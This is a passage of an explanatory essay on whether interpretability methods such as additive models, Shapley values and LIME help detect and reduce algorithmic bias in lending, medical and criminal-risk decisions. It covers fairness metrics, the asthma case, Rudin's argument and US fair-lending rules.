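# Interpretability as a remedy for algorithmic bias in high-stakes decisions, and its cost to privacy

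## What interpretability is asked to do about unfair decisions

Lenders, hospitals and employers use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, how likely a patient is to fall seriously ill, or how well an applicant suits a job. A model can be accurate on average and still serve one group worse than another, which researchers call algorithmic bias. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and the term also covers the methods that help them do so. Policymakers have embraced interpretability. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability, and *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. Those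 who pair the two expect that people who can see how a model works will find its unfairness and correct it.

When a lender in the United States refuses a car loan because its model scored the application just below the cutoff, it must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit rules, publishes a sample notice with a space for these reasons, where the lender might put "length of employment" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". A hospital's model might give a surgical patient a 4 percent risk of serious complications, too low for a bed on the closely monitored ward. The patient probably never hears of the score, which goes to a doctor who has to decide how much weight to give it.

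The refused applicant wants to know whether the lender had the facts right, whether race or sex affected the decision, and what would change the answer next time. O'Shaughnessy recounts that US lawmakers required lenders to give reasons so that applicants could correct errors or improve their credit, and because they expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less. The patient has the same interest in a correct record but usually receives no notice to start from. The doctor urgently needs to know only whether to trust the score for this patient or overrule it. A developer wants to find and repair faults across all patients or borrowers. Pi notes that an engineer may therefore prefer an explanation faithful to the model's workings, while an end user may prefer a concise one that leaves detail out. A regulator wants to know whether thousands of decisions add up to unlawful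 discrimination.

These interests can conflict. A lender may want explanations that justify its decisions and keep customers content, but such explanations are of little use to an applicant looking for grounds to appeal. O'Shaughnessy points out that when only the developers see the explanations, the same people produce the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it.

### How bias enters a model

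Developers train a model on past records, which may cover some people much better than others. A lender with few past customers from one group has little data for scoring new applicants from that group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes how such a lender can approve both groups at equal rates and still treat them unequally, because it picks qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. Small samples also make bias harder to measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that standard measures frequently flag gaps in small subgroups that are essentially noise, and miss significant gaps in larger ones, because auditors compare a single number with a fixed threshold.

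Label bias occurs when the label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict, is a distorted measure of what matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show whom the police arrested, which depends partly on where the police look. Hiring models may learn from interviewers' ratings, and Ferrara warns that using such ratings uncorrected counts the raters' prejudice as part of the candidates' merit. A deployed health algorithm had the same problem because it used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were.

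Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, on the basis of which law or ethics restricts differential treatment. Deleting them from the data fails as a safeguard because other inputs can act as proxies, as a postcode may for race or a career gap for sex. Hardt and colleagues call such inputs "redundant encodings". *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that deletion can even make decisions less fair. For example, students with money can retake standardised tests and train for them, so the same mark may predict different success at college in different groups. A model without access to the group cannot allow for that difference.

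A model that is sound for the population it was fitted to can also be unfair to a different one. A complication score fitted to patients at a city teaching hospital may misjudge patients at a rural one, and a bank's mix of borrowers changes over the years. An explanation of the model's rule can reveal a suspicious use of postcode fairly directly, but it helps much less with a bad label or a changed population, because those faults lie in how the rule relates to the world outside the model.

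### Measuring unfairness

Testing whether explanations reveal bias requires a measure of bias. The figures below describe an invented lender and include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender can observe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved | 68 | 50 |
| Approved and repaid | 64 | 40 |
| Approved and defaulted | 4 | 10 |

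Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The lender fails this test because it approves 68 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. The disparate-impact ratio divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the comparison group's rate, which here gives 50/68, or 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule, which Ferrara attributes to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

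Equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only people with the same actual outcome. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must applicants who would default. The lender meets this criterion because it approves 80 percent of the applicants who would repay in each group (64 of 80 and 40 of 50) and 20 percent of those who would default (4 of 20 and 10 of 50).

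A score is calibrated if it matches the actual repayment rate in each group. For example, of the people who score 70 percent, 70 percent repay in both group A and group B. Once the lender has reduced the score to a yes or a no, the matching test is whether approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and whether refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups. The lender fails this test too, because 94 percent of its approved applicants repay in group A and only 80 percent in group B.

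Hardt and colleagues prefer equalized odds to demographic parity because demographic parity would rule out even a perfect forecast whenever the groups repay at different rates. Their argument relies on the record of who repaid being accurate. If that record is biased, the error rates measured against it will be biased too.

The lender could not repair all of its failures at once. Write *p* for a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who would repay; *t* for the share of those good borrowers whom the lender approves; and *f* for the share of defaulters whom it approves. The share of approved applicants who repay is then

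*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups, so if *p* differs, the result must differ too unless the lender approves no defaulters. To raise group B's 80 percent to about 94 while still approving its 40 good borrowers, the lender could approve only two or three of the group's 50 defaulters. It approves one in five defaulters in group A, so equalized odds would fail. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The approval rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so under equalized odds it would be the same in both groups only if *t* equals *f*. The lender would then approve good and bad borrowers equally often, which *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes as "rather impractical".

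This conflict became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones (Matsui Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can be calibrated within each group, and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in each group, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The proof applies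 whether people or software assign the scores, and fully understanding the model would not remove the conflict.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and a general form of calibration at once. They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because two groups whose data differ will always fail some further test. But they count every statistical difference between the groups as a violation, even differences nobody would call unfair, so the checklist result is less damaging than it sounds.

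A partial solution, proposed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), is to require calibrated scores and equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. A lender that managed this would have scores that mean the same thing for everyone, and good borrowers in both groups would have equal odds of approval. By the formula above, though, its approved borrowers would still repay at different rates in the two groups.

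The choice of criterion has legal consequences, and in the United States these changed in 2026. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed one group more than another without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, contained an "effects test" for this purpose. In April the agency removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

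Courts may still reverse part of this. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side, reports that two community organisations sued over the credit rule on October 29. States can also set their own rules. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) describes a challenge from lenders who object that the state's rule pushes them toward race-conscious choices. The federal regulation still requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. If a gap in outcomes is no longer enough for a federal case, plaintiffs may have to rely more on evidence about how a model reached its decisions.

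### Three kinds of interpretability

An explanation is a statement to a person of why a model produced a particular output. A readable model, often called inherently interpretable, is simple enough for a person to inspect its whole decision rule, as with a short table of credit points, so it needs no separate explanation method. Post hoc explanations are produced after training, for models that people cannot read directly. One kind, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Another, the counterfactual explanation, describes what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Researchers also study a neural network's internals by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and trying to establish what they represent.

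### What researchers claim for explanations

Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles, from 2016 onwards, that link explanation to fairness, and sorted the articles' claims into seven types. They ran their main database search in September 2022, before most of the work on the internals of large language models. Throughout the survey, they distinguish between observing unfairness, which they call an epistemic goal, and changing it, which they call a substantial one.

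Three of the claims concern observing whether and why a model is unfair. According to these claims, explanations let people report whether a model meets a formal criterion of fairness, trace an unfair result to the inputs or training records behind it, and judge for themselves whether a system is fair. Explanations could add to outcome figures, which can miss differences relevant to fairness. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only decisions, outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish some situations that people would intuitively judge differently. Ferrara adds that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, leaving approval rates equal.

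However, popular tools often don't measure whether decisions are fair. Many of the articles check whether a feature attribution gives race or sex a low score. Deck and colleagues object that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. Proxies can carry race into the decision unnoticed, and where base rates differ, a lender may have to use race deliberately to equalise approval rates. A company can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair.

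Two further claims are that explanations help people make decisions fairer. In the first, developers use explanations to reduce formal unfairness, for example by dropping inputs that an attribution flags or by retraining the model with a penalty for relying on them. In the second, domain experts and affected people use explanations to apply ideas of fairness that no formula captures, perhaps by overruling a decision that seems wrong to them. Both uses can backfire. The wording of hate speech varies with its target, so a detector made to ignore such group differences may favour the patterns typical of the majority. Deck and colleagues find little evidence that existing explanations help people overrule decisions well, and they cite work in which people relied on AI advice too much or too little.

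Another claim is that explanations make people feel more fairly treated. That changes people's opinions without changing the model. Deck and colleagues cite Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022), who found that the effect of explanations on perceived fairness depended mostly on whether the outcome favoured the person judging. Deck and colleagues therefore prefer accurate perceptions of fairness to merely positive ones.

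The vaguest claim is that explanation helps achieve fairness, with no kind of fairness or mechanism specified. Some articles treat explanation as necessary for fairness and others as sufficient. The invented lender is a counterexample to both views. An auditor with the outcome data can compute the lender's approval and error rates without inspecting the model, and publishing the full decision rule would not narrow any gap between groups.

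Showing that explanations reveal unfairness takes different evidence from showing that they reduce it. The first requires evidence that explanations track what the model does and that people who read them identify biased models more reliably. Reducing unfairness also requires someone with the power and the motive to act. Refused applicants have a motive but little power to change a model, and the lender who could change it may not want to. It therefore makes sense to ask first what readable models, feature attributions and network internals allow an inspector to see, and then what clinicians, lenders and refused applicants manage to do with that information.

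### The concern about privacy

Explanations that help an inspector understand a model may also help someone who is after personal data, because they release information beyond the decision, about the model and sometimes about the people in its training records. Pi reports research in which attackers who exploited explanations succeeded more often than attackers who saw only predictions, especially when the explanations came from backpropagation, a technique that traces an output back through the network's calculations. One aim of such attacks is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Pi also cites experiments in which protecting the data with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is released, made explanations harder to interpret. Even simply comparing approval rates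 requires a record of each applicant's race or sex, which some applicants would rather a lender did not hold.

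## Models simple enough to read

The usual readable model in lending is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Each input has a linear effect on the total, so in a medical model an extra year of age adds the same amount for a patient of 20 as for one of 80. Generalized additive models also add up the effects of the inputs, but they allow each effect to be nonlinear. Much of the current case for readable models depends on them.

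### How an additive model works

An additive model has the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

In a model of deaths from pneumonia, *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*. The inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are facts such as age and temperature. Each function *f* turns one input into points, and *b* is a starting score that all patients share. The link function *g* converts *p* into the total score, *s*. For yes-or-no outcomes, developers normally use the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

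Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted models of this kind to hospital records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A starting score of about −2.2 means a 10 percent risk of death, close to the average in their pneumonia data. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about a point, which raises the risk to 23 percent. Being 86 adds another 0.35, which brings the risk to 30 percent, and a doctor can check the sum by hand.

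Each function depends on a single input, so developers can plot it as a curve and experts can judge whether its shape makes sense. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The team found that the data contained no heart rates in that range, because normal and unmeasured rates were both recorded as zero. The age curve jumped at 67, perhaps because patients' insurance and habits changed when they retired. It also dipped after 100, an age few patients had reached. Caruana (2022) later corrected the dip by forcing the curve never to fall with age.

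A sum of separate curves cannot capture cases where one input matters more when another is present. Caruana and colleagues therefore added functions of two inputs, which they plotted as heat maps. One showed that cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. The model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

Pairs of variables are harder to read than single curves, because the heat map for a pair shows only a correction to the two separate curves. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an explainable boosting machine, a popular type of additive model, on loans from the Lending Club platform. The heat map for income and loan size seemed to show that high earners with small loans were more likely to default, which went against financial sense. The separate curves ran in the expected directions, though, so the model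 as a whole may still have rated such borrowers as safe. Schwartz and colleagues found that including nine pairs improved their accuracy measures by 0.4 percent at most, and suggested that lenders could sometimes leave pairs out.

A model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmission within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. No doctor will study a graph of each one, so the team sorted the terms by how much each added to a particular patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 mattered. A doctor can check one patient's score this way, but a harmful term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

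### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model, a neural network, reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

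The researchers were also testing a program that learned if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that one night the program learned that a history of asthma makes a patient less likely to die of pneumonia. The team took this rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

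A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have looked safe because they received extra care. The team decided to use only models they could understand, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

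Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on the records of 9,847 patients from the project. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The rule-learning program had not revealed the last two patterns. Reading a model shows only what that model learned, so it may miss other misleading patterns in the data.

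The team could repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or by redrawing it so that asthma added points. Developers centre each curve so that its points average zero across the training data, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. Deleting it also leaves the other curves as they were. After either edit, asthma itself no longer counts towards sending a patient home.

The redrawn curve is an expert's estimate, because the records do not show how many asthmatics would die without prompt care. Caruana (2017) noted in another talk that collecting such data would be unethical. Other curves may also keep part of the distortion, because the training process fitted them together. For example, asthmatics often wheeze, and the model has a separate input for wheezing. Deleting asthma from the data before training would probably make this worse, since related inputs would then absorb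 more of its effect.

The underlying fault was a form of label bias. The models learned to predict death after whatever care a patient had received, while the hospital needed to know the risk of death without hospital care. Editing the asthma curve does not correct this bias for other conditions that make doctors act quickly. Caruana points out that the unedited model would suit an insurer, who wants to forecast deaths under existing care. Inspecting the model was therefore not enough to judge whether the curve was wrong, because that depended on how people meant to use it.

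### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in one case out of ten, people have little reason to trust it in any given case.

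Rudin also argues that opaque models are easy to misuse. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but many may not know that the score omits it. The score also requires more than 130 entries, so if staff mistyped one in a hundred, more than half of the forms would contain an error.

Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A reader can see immediately that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object. But a reader can't detect the label bias in arrest records from the list alone.

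Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful inputs such as income or blood pressure. Many people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the opaque entries performed no better. Readable models can also help developers find mistakes in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains.

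Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one, to explain why accurate, readable models might be common. Limited data can rarely identify a single best model, so this set is often large and varied, and a larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. A readable alternative is therefore probable in many fields but not guaranteed, and Rudin concedes that finding one can take heavy computation and expert work.

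Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Companies have little reason to report this voluntarily, since it is hard to charge per use for three rules that anyone can copy.

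### Whether accuracy suffers

Recent credit studies give mixed support. Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used records of credit defaults in Taiwan. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The table gives the AUCs from these studies alongside those from Caruana and colleagues' two hospital datasets.

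| Prediction task | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Default, Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Default, Taiwan | 0.719 | – | 0.775 |
| Default, Southern Europe | 0.734 | – | 0.792 |

Wherever researchers included an additive model, it matched or slightly beat the opaque ones. Logistic regression did worse, and in the last two rows it trailed by almost 0.06. Out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, the opaque model would rank about six more correctly than logistic regression, which could matter a great deal to a lender. These two results count against Rudin's suggestion that even logistic regression often does as well as complex models, but they don't show whether an additive model would have closed the gap. The Lending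 Club result may also overstate the additive model's relative performance, because Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively.

Broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explainable boosting machines ranked ahead of XGBoost, a leading opaque method that combines many decision trees, on a collection of datasets for predicting quantities.

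Readable models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to XGBoost on some datasets but did far worse on others. On one dataset, it scored 0.48 and XGBoost scored 0.94 on the same measure. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.84 on that dataset, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong readable model.

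Developers cannot easily know in advance which readable model will work best. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were usually best. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults or a patient dies, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would be. A lender that tries one readable model and finds it inadequate has therefore not shown that it needs an opaque one.

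In medicine, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) found that XGBoost separated hospital patients by their risk of falling better than a readable score did. But XGBoost's results were more sensitive to where the researchers drew the line between risk levels, and staff could audit the readable score more easily. An opaque model can also be converted into a readable one after training. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this for heart transplants, turning a trained model into a nomogram, a chart from which doctors can add up a patient's risk. The chart then replaces the opaque model.

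Kanziga and colleagues kept a readable logistic regression and added an opaque correction for its errors. On the Taiwan data this hybrid was as accurate as XGBoost. They labelled a person's prediction opaque if less than 70 percent of it came from the logistic regression. They then used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict whether people had a bank account. The share of predictions that were opaque was 18 percentage points higher for rural than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most primary schooling than for those with more.

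If lenders used such a hybrid, the people already least served by banks might get the weakest explanations. But part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured opacity. They calculated the readable share of a prediction by dividing the readable part's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. With a correction of 0.1, a person whom the readable part scores at 0.6 gets a readable share of 86 percent, while a person scored at 0.1 gets only 50 percent. Predictions for groups that own fewer bank accounts will therefore tend to look more opaque even when the corrections are equally large. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours people with high scores, and leave an alternative for future work.

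### Readable but unfair

Alcarva's study shows most directly that a readable model can treat groups unequally. None of the models used protected attributes as inputs, yet the logistic regression had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and economic position, well below the four-fifths mark. Among creditworthy applicants, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for that group. The neural network was more accurate but had a worse ratio, 0.58, so choosing the readable model would have narrowed the gap but left most of it.

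Reweighing raised the ratio much more, to 0.85, and lowered AUC by 0.011. This method gives some training records more influence than others, so that group membership and repayment are no longer statistically linked in the training data. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model when a second model can infer people's group from its predictions, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. The debiased model was therefore both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the untreated logistic regression. A regulator who cared only about the gap in approvals would have narrowed it more by requiring one of these corrections than by requiring a readable model.

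Reading a model can still help locate the source of a gap between groups. In an additive model, the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of the differences in their average points on each curve. A lender that knows applicants' groups can therefore work out how much of the gap comes from postcode and how much from length of employment. Without that knowledge, the lender can't do this, because nobody can tell from the shape of the postcode curve which group lives where. Nor does the calculation establish whether a difference is justified, since length of employment may help predict repayment.

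Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on protected attributes. Caruana recommends keeping variables such as race and sex in the data, so that readers can see what the model learned from them and remove it before anyone uses the model. If developers leave race out, proxies can absorb its effect, and the bias becomes harder to find. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) defends leaving protected attributes out and shows that this can reduce discrimination without necessarily reducing accuracy. Alcarva's results are consistent with that finding, but show how large a gap can remain.

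American lenders may have little choice in how they reduce bias. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, explains that the law generally forbids them to use protected attributes in credit decisions, arguably even to make the decisions fairer. Outside mortgage lending, they are generally not allowed to collect data on applicants' race. Methods that need such data, such as reweighing, are therefore unlikely to be acceptable and often impossible to carry out. The review suggests training many models without protected attributes and choosing one that is both accurate and less unequal. This approach relies on the Rashomon set that Rudin describes, in which models that predict equally well can differ in fairness as well as readability. The lender would still need at least an estimate of applicants' race or sex to compare the models' fairness.

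### Whether anyone needs to understand the model

Some philosophers doubt that high-stakes models must be understandable. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares these models to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong, so a convincing explanation can mislead. London would rather restrict each system to tasks for which careful tests have shown it to be reliable.

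The asthma case shows how demanding such tests would have to be. The neural network was accurate on patients whom the researchers had held back from training, but this did not reveal that it would have been dangerous to use, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. In a drug trial, researchers change patients' treatment and observe what happens. In a comparable test of the network, they would have let it influence admissions, under close supervision, and counted the deaths. London's standard, strictly applied, would have kept the network out of use until it passed such a test. But a hospital might well have mistaken accuracy on old records for the reliability that London has in mind. Such tests are harder still in lending, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

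Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, accept that reliability can justify believing a medical model's output without understanding how the model works, but deny that reliability alone justifies acting on it. A doctor must still consider what would be good for the patient, and an accurate forecast does not settle that.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard people do not meet. Judges and loan officers cannot report the processes in their brains, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. We usually accept explanations based on what a person believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues argue that comparable explanations should be enough for algorithms, and that some proposed rules would demand more than is necessary or helpful.

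In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some situations, including automated transport. Another reason for a double standard is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every branch of a bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants at one desk. However, investigators can rerun a model with a single input changed, which they cannot do with a loan officer.

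In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*, Peters (2023) questions whether people are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues suppose. People who give a reason for a decision often feel bound to act consistently with it, so the reason helps predict what they will do even if it began as a rationalisation. An explanation attached to an opaque model does not constrain the model's next decision in this way. The objection applies much less to a readable model, because its stated rule is the one that produces the decisions.

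Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies be required to report how well readable models perform on the same task, could appeal to both sides of this dispute. People who value understanding would learn how much performance, if any, they would give up for it in each case. People who care only about reliability would lose nothing by using a readable model that performed equally well. To be useful for questions of bias, the report would have to give results for each group as well as overall accuracy.

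## Scores that say which inputs mattered

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. It is the usual substitute when a lender's model is opaque and the lender can't show an auditor a weight or a curve for each input, as it could with a readable model. An auditor looking for bias can check whether race, sex or a likely proxy has a large score.

### How to calculate an attribution

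The best-known attributions are Shapley values. They are named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who had contributed unequally. In a credit model, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. An analyst starts from the average, as if knowing nothing about the applicant, and then reveals the inputs one at a time. Income's contribution is the change in the expected score when the analyst reveals it. This change may depend on which inputs came earlier, so the Shapley value is its average over every possible order.

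For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a baseline, usually the training data. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*, and the second is the change in the average score from revealing *j* after them. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia model would form about 70 trillion sets, so programs such as SHAP, the most popular implementation, often estimate the values from a sample.

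If a model is simply a weighted sum of its inputs, the order makes no difference and the formula reduces to

contribution = weight × (value − average).

LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights describe roughly how the opaque model behaves for people with similar records. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, applied LIME to a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. For one defendant whom the network rated high risk, LIME pointed to the number of prior offences, the length of the jail stay and the fact that the defendant was not over 45.

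### When postcode stands in for race

Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + 3 × postcode index, and higher scores favour the applicant. Everyone has the same income. Two equal-sized racial groups, A and B, average 0.8 and 0.2 on the postcode index, so the overall average is 0.5. An applicant from group A with an index of 0.8 gets a postcode attribution of 3 × (0.8 − 0.5), or +0.9. An applicant from group B with an index of 0.2 gets −0.9. Income gets an attribution of zero because everyone earns the average. Race gets no attribution because it is not an input, but the groups' average scores still differ by 1.8.

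An auditor who looks only for race will miss this gap. Averaging the postcode attributions over all applicants also hides it, because the positive and negative values cancel to zero. Averaging their absolute values shows that postcode matters, but not which group it harms. To find the gap, the auditor has to compare the average postcode attribution in group A, +0.9, with the average in group B, −0.9.

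An auditor can use Shapley values to break down an opaque model's score gap between groups by input, much as with an additive model, because each applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the baseline average. The auditor again needs to know or estimate each applicant's group.

Popular tools give little help with this. Alikhademi and colleagues reviewed four, including LIME, and found that none had a feature for examining the effect of sensitive attributes. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes a real parallel to the postcode example. Language models assessing mortgage applications denied those from minority neighbourhoods more often than those from white neighbourhoods with the same financial profile, though the size of the effect varied between models.

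### Race in New York mortgage decisions

In mortgage lending, researchers can compare groups directly. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) explains that US law requires nearly every mortgage lender to report each applicant's race, sex and income along with its decision. The CFPB publishes these records every year and uses them to pursue lenders that discriminate.

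Giudici and Neelakantan (2024), in *Shapley values and fairness*, analysed 157,269 such applications from New York in 2017. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, to predict which loans lenders declined. Race was one of the seven inputs, unlike in the postcode example. They compared large loans with small ones, split at the median amount. About 6 percent of the loans counted as declined, so they randomly discarded approved loans until the two outcomes were equally common. The table gives race's share of the total attribution and its rank among the inputs.

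| Model | All loans | Small loans | Large loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% (1st of 7) | 13% (2nd of 6) | 43% (1st of 6) |
| Random forest | 3% (7th of 7) | 1% (5th of 6) | 91% (1st of 6) |

In *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023) found that race accounted for 33 percent of the attribution in a logistic regression but only 4 percent in a random forest, and they called the forest "ethically preferable". Giudici and Neelakantan later studied the same applications. Race barely seemed to matter in a random forest until they looked at large loans separately. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears when the subgroups are combined.

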